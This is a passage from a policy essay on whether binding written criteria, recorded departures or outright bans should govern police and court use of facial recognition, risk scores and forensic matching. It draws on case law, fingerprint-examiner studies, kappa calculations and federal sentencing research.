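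Robert Dillon's case fits this account well, because the "93% match" could serve as an anchor and the warrant application left out a licence plate check. But the legal standard was already vague, and keeping it vague does not keep numbers out of warrant applications when the software supplies them. Judicial intuition did not protect Richardson either, though the case went before two judges.

A more direct remedy is to require officers to list the checks that found nothing and the obvious checks that nobody made. This requirement would itself be a written criterion, and Kerr's argument is a good reason to adopt it.

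### Suspicion that someone can explain

If the judge knew everything the police knew, Kerr's objection would be much weaker, but Brennan-Marquez's would remain. He imagines a "Contraband Detector" that identifies homes likely to contain illegal weapons and is right 80% of the time. It uses more than 100 variables, and officers can't tell which mattered for a given address. Berman (2020), in *Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data*, asks a similar question about a model that predicts which cars carry drugs, and notes that courts have consistently rejected such statistical evidence when humans offer it, because it is insufficiently individual.

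Brennan-Marquez thinks a judge should refuse a warrant that rests on the detector alone. In his view, probable cause requires an explanation of why the facts point to wrongdoing. The judge can then compare that explanation with the best innocent one and check that the police's explanation is consistent with the Constitution and other law. He would let police use a tool's output as one of their facts if a person can trace how the tool reached it.

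Brennan-Marquez's best example is *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979). Police with a warrant to search a tavern for heroin also searched the customers, and found heroin on a man who had been playing pinball. The Supreme Court ruled against the police because they had known nothing about him except that he was there. He doubts that the result would have changed if a study had shown that 51% of the tavern's afternoon customers had links to drugs. A customer has an obvious innocent reason for being in a tavern, and the police had no information that counted against it.

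On this view, a face match is weak evidence, but not for the same reason as the Contraband Detector's output. Anyone can understand the theory that a suspect looks like the man on film because he is that man. But a search through millions of photographs can also turn up a lookalike, which gives the suspect a good innocent explanation.

Asking an officer to write out how Dillon could be guilty would have helped Dillon more than asking for a higher score. The officer would have had to explain how a man from Fort Myers came to be a regular customer in Jacksonville Beach.

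But people are good at inventing explanations. In *United States v. Sokolow* (1989), federal agents stopped a man who had flown from Honolulu to Miami for two days, paid for his ticket with a roll of $20 bills and apparently used a false name. The Supreme Court found the suspicion reasonable, and he was carrying cocaine. The agents thought the name was false because his telephone was in his roommate's name. An innocent traveller could have fitted the same story. Brennan-Marquez largely leaves open whether probable cause also requires some minimum probability. Without that minimum, a plausible story could justify searching many innocent people.

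*A Mild Defense of Our New Machine Overlords*, a 2017 response, accepts his account of probable cause but disputes his claim that machines can't give the explanations a judge needs. It objects that his imaginary device hides flaws in the argument.

### The case for putting a number on it

Vague standards can conceal large disagreements. Kerr cites a survey of 166 federal judges whose estimates of the certainty needed for probable cause ranged from 10% to 90%, with an average of about 45%. Judge Danny Boggs suggested roughly 5 to 10%, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judge Boggs and Probable Cause*. Under the formula for choosing a cut-off, a judge who searches at 10% treats a missed search as nine times as bad as a mistaken one, and a judge who waits for 90% does the opposite, so the two could agree about the facts of a case and still decide it differently.

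Goldberg proposes a minimum percentage, mainly for cases in which a dog, a DNA test or a face match replaces the officer's own judgement. She points out that courts already rule on whether, for example, a dog that is right 58% of the time is reliable enough, but don't say what the minimum is. In reply to Kerr, she argues that his dormitory study describes a group, while a positive result from a tool concerns the particular suspect, and that judges can discount badly collected figures.

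She accepts that a numerical minimum could distort a decision when the judge also has to weigh other evidence, so in those cases she would use it only as a benchmark. Suppose a face recognition system is right 42% of the time and the suspect also looked nervous. If the minimum were 45%, the judge would need little more evidence, but if it were 60%, the judge would need much more. The judge should also ask how the police arrived at the 42%. If they normally use the system on people who look nervous, the figure already reflects nervousness, and counting nervousness again would exaggerate the evidence.

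Courts can get even simple figures wrong. Goldberg describes a case involving a dog called Dusty, who sniffed on 89 occasions and alerted on 57. Of those alerts, 25 led to no drugs. An investigator testified that almost 30% of the alerts were wrong, apparently because he had divided 25 by 89 instead of by 57, which gives 44%. If courts decided cases by a numerical minimum, a mistake like this could change the outcome.

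Goldberg's proposal would also be hard to apply to face searches until police calibrate their systems, because the percentage she wants is the share of positive results that are correct. Crespo's *Probable Cause Pluralism* offers a middle course, with a common framework for assessing the evidence and the person who presents it, and for deciding how certain the judge must be about each.

### Policies that must leave room for exceptions

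In England the law limits how rigid a police policy can be. Under the rule against fettering discretion, a public authority may adopt a policy on how to use its discretion, but must not apply the policy without regard to the individual case. *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970) concerned government grants for industrial equipment, which the government refused for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords ruled against the company, holding that the government could have a rule that precise as long as it would listen to anyone with something new to say.

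A police force can therefore set a firm criterion as long as it will consider a serious argument for an exception. It could not order its officers to arrest everyone above a certain score, because the 1984 Act leaves the decision to the officer, who must personally suspect the person. An absolute ban on arrests without corroboration might also be unlawful, though it is hard to see who would challenge it, except perhaps a victim.

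English courts also require authorities to follow their published policies unless there is a good reason not to, as the UK Supreme Court confirmed in *Lumba* in 2011. Together the two principles make a published criterion binding by default and require officers to justify exceptions. Neither principle applies to an Act of Parliament, which can make a criterion absolute. This makes Webster's question about which safeguards will go into the Police Reform Bill more important.

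It is less certain that the rule against fettering discretion applies to live facial recognition cameras. Norfolk and Suffolk Constabularies' *LFR Legal Mandate* confirms that no dedicated Act governs the technology. Police rely partly on common-law powers to use it, and the courts developed the rule mainly for statutory powers.

### Lowering the threshold after an attack

Suffolk Police's policy on live facial recognition allows the kind of exception that English law encourages. The force recommends a threshold of 0.55, on a different algorithm from the one most British forces use. According to PoliticsHome's *Home Office Not Monitoring How Police Use Live Facial Recognition*, the policy says the force will stay at or above this level "where operationally possible", unless someone can justify a lower one to the authorising officer. The policy gives the example of a search for suspects in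 the area immediately after a terrorist attack.

Suppose an attacker will pass the cameras in a crowd of 20,000 people. At the recommended threshold, the software has an 80% chance of spotting him and raises two false alerts. At a lower threshold, it has a 95% chance and raises 40. Lowering the threshold is worth the 38 extra false alerts if missing him would be more than about 250 times as bad as a false alert (38/0.15). Many people would say missing him is that bad after a bombing, but hardly anyone would say so of a shoplifter, so one fixed threshold can't be right for both. Police may also have only a blurred picture of the attacker, which would lower his score and make the software more likely to miss him at the recommended threshold.

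But a false alert is more dangerous than usual in these conditions, because the officers who respond may be armed and may believe they are approaching a bomber. They also have 40 alerts to check instead of two, so they may check each one less carefully. False alerts could also be more common for some ethnic groups, as they were with NEC's algorithm at lower thresholds, and Suffolk would need to know whether its own system has the same problem. The force could avoid many false alerts by limiting the watchlist to the attack suspects.

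The 0.55 threshold can also be misleading. In August 2026 Suffolk Constabulary's *Live facial recognition helping keep people safe in Suffolk* announced three days of deployments with a van and equipment borrowed from Surrey Police. If the borrowed system uses a different algorithm, that threshold could be much stricter or looser than the force intends.

A larger risk is that officers start using the exception for ordinary crimes. The terrorist attack is only an example, and "operationally possible" could cover a shortage of staff. A Home Office source told PoliticsHome that the government keeps no record of the settings that forces use, so it would be slow to notice such use. Essex Police also allow a lower threshold based on intelligence, but require a full rationale in the written authority for the deployment.

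An officer who lowers the threshold because a case feels serious is making an ad hoc judgement, even if the decision is right. Suffolk's provision is better because it sets a default level and specifies who must approve a change, but the wording that PoliticsHome quotes includes no test that a proposed change could fail. The force could allow a lower threshold only when there is an immediate threat to life from a suspect officers have grounds to believe is nearby. An authorising officer who relied on this test after a bombing would also have to apply it to a gunman on the run, and to refuse a lower threshold for a series of shop thefts, even if local businesses complained.

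## Two further answers: recorded departures and prohibition

Suffolk's approach to terrorist attacks is a default with approved exceptions. A police force could apply the same approach more generally, as a compromise between fixed criteria and case-by-case judgement. Reviewers would follow the criteria unless they wrote down a reason for departing from them, and someone else would check the reasons. Other critics think some AI outputs should never lead to a stop or an arrest, and that writing criteria for such outputs mainly makes them look respectable.

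### Designing a departure

The default has to be definite enough for anyone to tell when an officer has departed from it. Suppose a police force requires officers to have at least one item of evidence that doesn't depend on appearance, such as phone records or fingerprints, before making an arrest after a face match. Anyone reviewing the arrest can check whether the officer had such an item. If the default required only "reliable evidence", officers could describe most departures as compliance and would record very few.

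The force then lists the grounds for departing. A good ground is a fact that the default doesn't cover but that matters to its purpose, for example that the witness had known the suspect for years before the crime. A high similarity score should not be on the list, because the default was written to require other evidence even when the score is high. Nobody can foresee every good reason, so the list also needs an entry for unforeseen circumstances, perhaps with approval from a more senior officer.

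Whoever approves a departure should have no stake in the arrest. In an emergency, the officer could act first and ask for approval within hours. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses an algorithm to help decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate, and requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) lists this requirement among the mechanisms that researchers still need to evaluate.

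For each request, the force would log what the default required, the ground the officer relied on, the evidence for and against the suspect, who approved or refused the request, and what happened afterwards. The officer should write the reason before learning the outcome, because a confession can make almost any reason look good. Green also wants agencies to track overrides for racial disparities, so the log would have to include the suspect's race.

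The force can then use the log to correct the rule. Suppose that after two years the log contains 40 arrests made because the witness already knew the suspect, and later evidence confirms 39 of them. That is 97.5%, above the 90% needed if a wrongful arrest is nine times as bad as a missed one. The force could reasonably write this ground into the default, so that officers no longer need special approval. It should keep counting, though, because a ground that is right only 90% of the time would still produce a record this good about 8% of the time. If the log also contains 30 arrests made because a colleague recognised the suspect in the footage, and later evidence confirms only 21, the force should remove that ground.

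The log is less useful for finding out whether the default is too strict, because when officers follow the default and make no arrest, they may never learn whether the suspect was guilty.

### The matrix used in bail hearings

Many American courts already have a default of this general kind for defendants awaiting trial. They use the Public Safety Assessment, a tool developed by the philanthropy Arnold Ventures that assigns points based on a defendant's age, current charge and record. It produces one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a warning flag for violence. A 30-year-old with another charge pending, one felony conviction, one recently missed court date and nothing else on his record scores 4 on both scales.

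To turn the scores into guidance for a judge, local policymakers draw up a table, or matrix, that matches scores to conditions of release, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, written for courts that use the tool. The cell for two scores of 4 might specify text reminders and a monthly meeting with a supervising officer. Another county could attach stricter conditions to the same scores. Choosing the conditions, like choosing a match threshold, is a policy decision, however accurate the tool is.

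Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (2022) advises courts to choose the least restrictive conditions that will help people appear in court and obey the law, and never to put detention or financial conditions in the matrix. California Courts (2024), in guidance on a similar matrix for a different tool, explains that detention is excluded because statutes and court rules determine who is eligible for it, and the matrix becomes relevant only after a decision to release. On this view, a judge who jails a defendant has not departed from the matrix, so a log of departures would miss the decisions with the most serious consequences for defendants.

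The matrix is also a weak default for the decisions it does cover. The same organisation's *Promoting Success* says that the matrix's levels and conditions are guidelines and that the judge always makes the final decision. Fresno County's *Using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* tells defendants and the public that judges consider the lawyers' arguments and the person's circumstances as well as the scores. To get recorded departures, a court could require judges to give a written reason whenever they impose harsher conditions than the matrix indicates. Federal judges already have to give reasons when they sentence outside the federal guidelines.

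Some exceptions are predictable enough to write into the matrix. The version for Davis County, Utah, published by Utah Courts, provides for stricter conditions when the charge is a violent offence or one of several other "step-up" offences. A judge there who increases supervision after a violent charge is following the matrix, so there are fewer departures to review.

Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research also recommends testing the tool on local data before using it, or after a year if that isn't possible, and again every few years. These tests can show whether defendants with higher scores miss more court dates, but a court would need a separate review to determine whether judges had good reasons for departing from the matrix.

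### Recording a judgement before seeing the answer

A written reason is worth little if the software's answer has already shaped how the reviewer sees the evidence. After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, an FBI database search returned the fingerprints of Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, as a possible match for a print on a bag of detonators. Examiners wrongly concluded that the print was his, and he spent two weeks in custody. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that the examiners had begun to see features in the blurred Madrid print that were really only in Mayfield's.

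Linear sequential unmasking is a procedure for preventing this. The cognitive scientist Itiel Dror and colleagues set it out in 2015, building on earlier work on DNA evidence. The examiner first studies only the material from the crime scene, and records what is visible and how certain each feature is. The examiner sees the suspect's material only after making this record. The examiner may then revise the record within limits, but must document each change.

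For a face search, an examiner would begin with the image of the offender and note its quality, the features it shows and any feature that would rule a candidate out. The examiner would then compare it with the candidate's photograph, without seeing the similarity score, and write down a conclusion. The examiner would see the score and the rest of the case file last, and would have to explain any change of mind.

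This could have helped Robert Dillon. If an examiner had already written that the man in the restaurant had no scar on his forehead, it would have been hard to dismiss Dillon's scar as a trick of the light. If the image was too poor to tell, the examiner would have had to write that down, and a supervisor could have asked why anyone was using it for a search.

The procedure works less well for candidates from face searches than for ordinary suspects, because the examiner knows that the software chose the candidate, even without seeing a score. A force could hide this by mixing the candidate's photograph with photographs of similar people whom the software had not returned, but someone would have to find those photographs. The note-taking would add little work. Three extra minutes on each of Britain's 25,000 monthly retrospective searches would add up to 1,250 hours a month, roughly the time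 of eight full-time staff.

Green thinks asking people for a preliminary decision before they see an algorithm's suggestion is promising, and cites studies in which this improved their decisions. Those studies did not involve police comparing faces, so a force should test the method on its own examiners. Records of the preliminary decisions would also improve the departure log by showing whether an examiner reached a conclusion independently or changed it after seeing the score.

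### Between ad hoc judgement and a rigid rule

Critics can argue that this compromise is unstable. If supervisors accept any sincere reason, officers are back to ad hoc judgement with more paperwork. If supervisors accept only a short list of reasons, they have written a longer rigid rule, which will fail in cases the list omits. Green makes a related complaint about human oversight in general, that policymakers ask for both consistency and discretion without admitting that the two conflict.

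One reply is to limit some departures more than others. Officers should need approval to arrest someone against the criteria, but not to let someone go. The officers who stopped Shaun Thompson could then have ended the stop as soon as he showed his passport, but they would have needed a reason that a senior officer accepted before arresting him for refusing to give fingerprints. The force should log both kinds of departure, because officers might be lenient mainly towards people like themselves.

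Officers and defence lawyers can also cite a recorded reason in later cases, which they cannot do with an ad hoc judgement. If an inspector approves an arrest because the witness was the suspect's neighbour, the next officer whose witness is a neighbour can ask for the same treatment, and a defence lawyer can ask why a case with a stranger as the witness was treated the same way.

This reply works well for arrests but less well for child protection, where a departure in either direction can do harm. A social worker who departs from a high risk score by leaving a child at home may be sparing an innocent family or leaving the child with a violent parent. Departures in both directions therefore need review, which brings the agency closer to the critics' dilemma. Any version of the reply also depends on supervisors sometimes refusing requests, and a supervisor who has approved 200 in a row is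 probably not reading them.

### Why some critics want prohibition

Green doubts that reviewers can do what such policies ask of them. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Most of the research he reviews suggests that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. He concludes that oversight policies give the public a false sense of security, make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty tools, and let the people in charge blame the reviewer for the results.

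Green's example is the arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit. The police chief at the time blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and insisted that facial recognition had not failed. Green holds the chief and the software companies more responsible, because they deployed a system that the chief admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

The example is weaker evidence against written criteria than it looks. Detroit had no facial recognition policy at the time, so Williams's arrest can't show that a binding policy would have failed. A search with a 96% error rate can still be useful for generating leads. Under the rule for choosing a cut-off, checking a candidate with a 4% chance of being the offender is worthwhile if a missed lead is more than 24 times as bad as a wasted enquiry (0.96/0.04). A missed lead in a murder case may well be that much worse, provided the police do nothing more than make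 the enquiry.

Green also argues that even if reviewers caught every mistake, police would still have a powerful means of surveillance, and critics would find it harder to argue against it. He therefore wants to ban police facial recognition, but not government algorithms in general. For other uses, an agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or an elected body would then have to approve it.

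British campaigners start from a similar objection. Big Brother Watch argues that people should not have to identify themselves to the police unless they are under suspicion, whereas live cameras check everyone who passes, however accurate they are. Liberty's *New Legal Framework for Law Enforcement Use of Biometrics, Facial Recognition* (2026), the campaign group's response to the Home Office consultation, argues that protesters often have good reasons to remain anonymous. It cites a 2019 finding that 38% of Londoners aged 16 to 24 would avoid events where police were using live facial recognition. Some of them might attend anyway, but losing even a fraction of that number would be serious for a protest.

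The two groups also have evidence that criteria can look strict without limiting much. The Metropolitan Police restricts its watchlists to serious crime for some purposes, but Big Brother Watch points out that the force's definition includes any recordable offence that could bring an adult a year in prison. Liberty found that every live deployment by the force in 2025 used a watchlist of between 14,919 and 16,883 people, with almost no variation across London. Lists chosen carefully for each location would be unlikely to be so similar in size, although the sizes alone don't prove that the names were the same.

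### What Liberty and Big Brother Watch would allow

Neither group asked for a complete ban in its February 2026 response. One use they address is operator-initiated facial recognition, in which an officer uses a mobile device to scan the face of someone in front of them.

| Use | Liberty | Big Brother Watch |
|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition | Barred by default. Allowed for specific missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; imminent threats to life or terrorist attacks; and suspects in listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years. An independent authority must approve each use in advance. In urgent cases police may start first, but must request approval within 24 hours and stop if it is refused | Barred. If Parliament won't agree, limits at least as strict as the EU's, which are the ones Liberty proposes |
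| Protests | All facial recognition barred | A very high bar for any use |
| Retrospective searches | Allowed for "qualifying offences", such as sexual, violent and terrorist offences and burglary | Allowed for suspects in qualifying offences, after less intrusive methods. Independent approval if the image doesn't come from the police |
| Passport, immigration and driving licence photographs | Barred. If Parliament allows searches, only in extreme cases with independent approval | Barred. Only databases of known offenders allowed |
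| Operator-initiated scans | Covered by the new law, with no separate test proposed | Allowed only in exceptional cases |
| Councils and shops | Councils covered by the same law, shops by separate rules | Barred |
| Emotion recognition | Supports a ban in principle | Wants restrictions at least like the EU's, which ban it in workplaces and schools |

Big Brother Watch's wording would exclude victims from both live and retrospective searches, so police could not search for the face of a kidnapped child. The group may not have intended this, since its fallback position on live cameras and the joint statement it signed in June 2026 both allow such searches.

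The groups disagree more deeply over who should approve retrospective searches. Many images of offenders come from shop cameras, doorbells and phones, so under Big Brother Watch's rule an independent body would have to approve a large share of searches. If half of the current searches used such images, that body would have to decide more than 400 a day, although limiting searches to qualifying offences would reduce the number. Liberty considers independent approval impractical for retrospective searches. It is probably right at close to the present volume, because officials with hundreds of requests a day would have little time to question any of them.

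The restrictions on databases are easier to apply. Detroit's software flagged Williams through his driving licence photograph. Either group's rule would have kept that photograph out of the search, so no examiner would have had to notice that he was the wrong man. But police would also fail to identify a guilty person who had a licence but no criminal record, even with a clear picture of the crime.

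### What a ban would prevent

Gikay argues that bans and moratoria take away useful tools and prevent anyone from gathering the evidence needed to regulate them well. He says several years of police use in Britain made possible two independent studies of bias and more than 900 arrests in a single year from live facial recognition in London. He compares the campaigns against it with earlier opposition to CCTV, which police now treat as indispensable.

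The number of arrests is weaker support than it seems, because some of those people may have been easy to find without the cameras. Big Brother Watch notes that police can put someone on a watchlist without first visiting their home. To measure what the cameras added, a force would have to try ordinary methods first, or compare wanted people on a watchlist with similar wanted people who were not on one.

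Researchers can also gather much of the evidence about bias without police using the system. The National Physical Laboratory used volunteers to measure the Cognitec algorithm's false matches, and could have done so before any force bought it. Green would require laboratory tests of the people as well as the software, first with members of the public and then with the officials who would use it. A legislature could ban arrests based on a system and still permit these tests.

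But some errors are too rare to study without large-scale use. London's ten false alerts amounted to about one for every 330,000 faces. If strict rules limited live cameras to 100,000 faces a year, there would be about a one in four chance of seeing any false alert in a given year, and no way to tell whether false alerts affected some groups more than others. Laboratory tests can't fully replace large-scale use, because volunteers don't behave like a real crowd in the rain. Gikay's argument is therefore strongest for live facial recognition, which the campaigners most want to stop.

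He doesn't want unrestricted use either, and proposes a default with controlled departures. Police could search for missing or vulnerable people without showing that a serious offence was involved. In other cases, they would need a serious harm to justify using live cameras or searching passport or immigration photographs. Minor offences would not qualify, but police could ask an independent body if they had an exceptional reason to use the technology for one. At least two officers would have to verify any match, and further checks would have to follow before police treated the person as a suspect.

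Gikay cites a government survey of 3,920 people to justify excluding minor offences. Support for live facial recognition was 88–89% for terrorism and murder but 56% for antisocial behaviour. Since 56% is still a majority, the survey is better evidence for setting stricter conditions for minor offences than for excluding them.

Gikay would let an officer of at least superintendent rank authorise most deployments. He sees no evidence that this system is failing, though Liberty's watchlist figures provide some. He would also let police add people wanted for minor offences to a watchlist if the main purpose of the deployment was to find serious offenders, which Big Brother Watch would forbid. A typical London list has about 16,000 names, so under his rule a few hundred serious offenders could justify scanning a crowd for thousands of people whose offences would not justify it on their own.

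## Do written criteria make reviewers agree?

Binding rules and recorded departures both depend on reviewers usually reaching the same answer when they apply the same criterion to the same material. If they don't, the outcome still depends on who reviews the file, and a supervisor can't tell a departure from an ordinary difference of opinion. Researchers have measured agreement among fingerprint examiners, judges and doctors, and have tested how well people review candidates from face searches. Most did not set out to test a written criterion, so much of the evidence about criteria is indirect.

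### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure is the share of cases in which two reviewers give the same answer, but it can make poor reviewers look good. Suppose two reviewers check the same 100 AI outputs. Each approves 90, and they agree on 84:

| | Second reviewer approves | Second reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer approves | 82 | 8 |
| First reviewer rejects | 8 | 2 |

Two people who each approved 90% of the outputs at random, without looking at them, would both approve 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and both reject 1% (0.1 × 0.1). They would therefore agree on 82% by chance. Cohen's kappa compares the reviewers' agreement above chance with the most they could have achieved:

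kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

kappa = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The 84% agreement in the table means little here because almost all of it is on outputs that both reviewers accepted. At least one reviewer rejected 18 of the outputs, but both rejected only two, so they had almost no shared idea of which outputs to stop.

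If each reviewer had approved 50 outputs and they had still agreed on 84, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.68. Kappa therefore depends on how common each answer is, so a force should be careful when comparing kappas from different kinds of case.

Neither measure shows whether the reviewers are right. Two reviewers who approve everything always agree, and the examiners who wrongly attributed the Madrid print to Brandon Mayfield agreed too. But disagreement limits how accurate reviewers can be. When two people give different answers to a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree in 16% of cases, their average error rate is at least 8%.

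### The 16-point fingerprint standard

For decades, fingerprint examiners in England and Wales could testify that two prints came from the same finger only after finding, by eye, at least 16 points in common. Points, also called ridge characteristics, are places where a ridge ends, divides or joins another. A Home Office minister dated the requirement to 1935, according to Hansard (2000), the official record of Parliament, while Solicitors Journal's *Fingers crossed* dates the national standard to 1953. The journal adds that 12 points had already become accepted as proof beyond doubt, so 16 was a deliberately strict number.

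From 1983, it was accepted that a fingerprint identification could be certain with fewer than 16 points, and on rare occasions the most experienced experts could give evidence about such a print. In 1988 the Home Office commissioned a review of whether the 16-point requirement was needed.

*Review of the Sixteen Points Fingerprint Standard in England and Wales* (Evett and Williams, 1996) found that experts who examined the same prints counted different numbers of points. According to Solicitors Journal, the review concluded that the standard had no scientific or logical basis.

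The rule required 16 points but did not define what counted as a point. On a smudged print, one examiner may see a ridge ending where another sees dirt. An examiner who is already convinced after 14 points has a reason to look for two more, and may find them. The rule therefore helped least on borderline prints, where examiners most needed it. Every examiner will pass a print with about 30 clear points. But if examiners' counts for a print are scattered evenly around 16, half of them will pass it and half will fail it, so two examiners chosen at random will disagree about half the time.

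A later American study, *Measuring What Latent Fingerprint Examiners Consider Sufficient Information for Individualization Determinations*, found the same problem. Examiners marked the points they relied on. The number of points an examiner marked was closely related to that examiner's own conclusion, but it was a fairly weak predictor of whether another examiner would identify the same print.

Finding 16 matching points did not guarantee a correct answer either. Scottish examiners, who also required 16 points, attributed a print from a murder scene to Shirley McKie, a police officer who swore she had not been there. Police arrested her in March 1998, and prosecutors charged her with perjury. According to Open University course material, a court unanimously found her not guilty in May 1999, and several experts from England and the United States disputed the identification. The Open University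 also points out that mechanically counting similarities leaves out any differences between the prints. One clear difference can rule out a match, however many points agree.

In 1994 the Association of Chief Police Officers began another review, which concluded that fingerprint evidence should rest on the expert's testimony rather than on a fixed number of matching points. The move to a "non-numerical system" came on 11 June 2001, according to Hansard's *Fingerprint evidence*. In the five years before the move, a project group examined the procedures of all 42 fingerprint bureaux in England and Wales.

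After the police gave up the fixed number, they still had written criteria, but the new ones covered the examiner and the laboratory instead of the print. Hansard (2001) records that 15 forces met an international quality standard, and that the rest met a national police standard with an independent audit at least once a year. According to Hansard (2002), the police also revised the training programme, and all 1,470 registered experts had to be able to work without a fixed number.

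It is unclear whether examiners agreed more or less often after the rule changed, because all of England and Wales switched on the same day and no bureau kept the old rule for comparison. The history does show that a precise number can fail to produce agreement if people have to decide for themselves what to count.

### Examiners without a fixed number

American fingerprint examiners generally work without a minimum number of matching points, and researchers have tested them repeatedly. The best-known test is a 2011 FBI study by Bradford Ulery and his colleagues. The study's 169 examiners wrongly matched 0.1% of the pairs of prints from different fingers and wrongly excluded 7.5% of the pairs from the same finger. The National Institute of Justice's *The History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study* (2022) describes the study's continuing influence on how the justice system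 understands forensic testimony.

The same team then tested repeatability (whether examiners agree with their own earlier decisions), as distinct from reproducibility (whether different examiners agree). In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012), 72 of the examiners judged 25 pairs again after about seven months. They repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions. Most of the changed decisions became "inconclusive", and outright reversals were rare. Since examiners changed about one identification in nine on a second look, it is unrealistic to expect two different examiners to agree much more often.

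A newer study is more relevant to AI outputs because software had selected the prints. Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, tested 156 examiners on prints from searches of the FBI's current fingerprint database, which is large enough to return very close lookalikes, much as a national face search does. Each examiner received 20 pairs from the same finger and 80 from different fingers. Examiners did not know these proportions and could not skip a comparison (To and Cuellar, 2026, *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*).

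| Examiner's response | Prints from the same finger | Prints from different fingers |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% |
| Exclusion | 4.2% | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Print not good enough to use | 15.8% | 17.2% |

When examiners reached a definite conclusion, they were right 94% of the time for prints from the same finger and 99.7% of the time for prints from different fingers. No two examiners made the same wrong identification, so a second examiner working independently would probably have caught most of them. But this finding rests on only about 23 wrong identifications (0.2%), and one examiner made most of them. A second examiner would help less with wrong exclusions, because a different examiner repeated 15% of those.

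In a third of their responses to prints from the same finger, examiners decided there was too little information to answer and chose "inconclusive" or "not good enough to use". A middle category prevents some errors, but it also gives examiners two boundaries to disagree about instead of one. In Cocoa Beach, where officers can record only a positive match or no match after a face search, two officers with slightly different doubts about the same picture could give opposite answers.

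Researchers can measure where each examiner sets these boundaries. In the 2025 study *Measuring factors associated with identification thresholds in fingerprint analysts*, examiners saw progressively more of a print over 13 stages and gave a conclusion at each one. A laboratory could use this procedure before and after introducing a written criterion to find out whether examiners had begun to change their answers at the same stage as one another.

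### Judges and the federal sentencing guidelines

American federal sentencing provides a larger test, because judges worked first without a numerical criterion, then with a binding one, and then with the same one as advice. Before November 1987, a federal judge could usually choose any sentence up to the maximum set by statute. An experiment published in 1974 had 50 judges in and around New York sentence defendants based on identical written reports. In one case the harshest judge chose 20 years in prison and a $65,000 fine, and the most lenient chose three years. Some of the variation arose because judges made different assumptions about how much of a sentence the defendant would serve before parole.

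Congress responded by creating a commission to write sentencing guidelines. The guidelines use a table of 258 boxes, arranged by the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's criminal record. Each box gives a range of sentences, with the top about 25% above the bottom. Judges could go outside the range only if prosecutors asked for a lower sentence because the defendant had helped them, or if the judge explained on the record why the case was unusual.

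Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999), in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, tested whether the guidelines made judges' sentences more similar. Many federal courthouses assign cases at random, so over enough cases the judges in a courthouse should receive similar defendants, and a lasting difference in their average sentences must come from the judges. The study covered 77,201 cases in 26 court offices between 1981 and 1993, and used a statistical model to account for differences due to chance.

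In 1986–87, before the federal sentencing guidelines, the expected difference between two judges in the same office was about 17% of the average sentence, or 4.9 months. In 1988–93 it was about 11%, or 3.9 months. The difference shrank less in months than as a share of the average sentence because sentences had become longer. Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback (1999), in *Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparity*, also found that the variation in sentences accounted for by the judge's identity fell, from 2.32% in 1984–85 to 1.24% in 1994–95.

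The guidelines may not have caused all of the fall. Congress had introduced mandatory minimum sentences for drug crimes in 1986, which also limited judges' choices. The largest fall came between 1986–87 and 1988–89, when only about half of the new cases came under the guidelines. In a more cautious comparison, which used the same judges and left out 1988, Anderson and colleagues found that the expected difference fell only from about 17% to 13%, which could be due to chance.

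A later change in the law shows more clearly how much binding force matters. In *United States v. Booker* (2005) the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory, and in 2007 it made it harder for appeal courts to overturn sentences outside the range. Judges still had to consult the table, but they could sentence outside its range. *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang, 2013) linked more than 600,000 defendants to their judges and again relied on random assignment. Before *Booker*, a judge who was one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) harsher than average gave sentences 2.6 months longer than the average judge. After the 2007 rulings, the difference was 5.3 months. The published article, *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (2014), covers almost 400,000 defendants and also reports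 that differences between judges doubled.

Her figures are on a different scale from those of Anderson and colleagues. If judges' averages follow a bell curve, two randomly chosen judges would differ on average by about 1.13 standard deviations, or roughly 2.9 months before *Booker* and 6.0 months after 2007. The studies cover different courts and handle cases differently, so their figures do not form one continuous series. But the increase after 2007 is large, and it did not require rewriting the table.

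Judges used their new freedom differently. Yang cites evidence from ten Boston judges. After *Booker*, some still sentenced below the range in about 16% of cases, as they had before, while others did so in as many as 53%. She also found that judges appointed after the ruling appeared to rely on the guidelines less than judges who had worked under them when they were mandatory. A police force should probably not expect officers who start under advisory criteria to follow them as uniformly as officers who started under binding ones.

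The sentencing studies compare judges' average sentences. The guidelines seem to have made judges more alike in overall severity, but these studies don't show how often two judges would have given the same person the same sentence. Two judges can have the same average and still disagree about every defendant. For example, one might be harsh on fraud and lenient on drugs, and the other the reverse.

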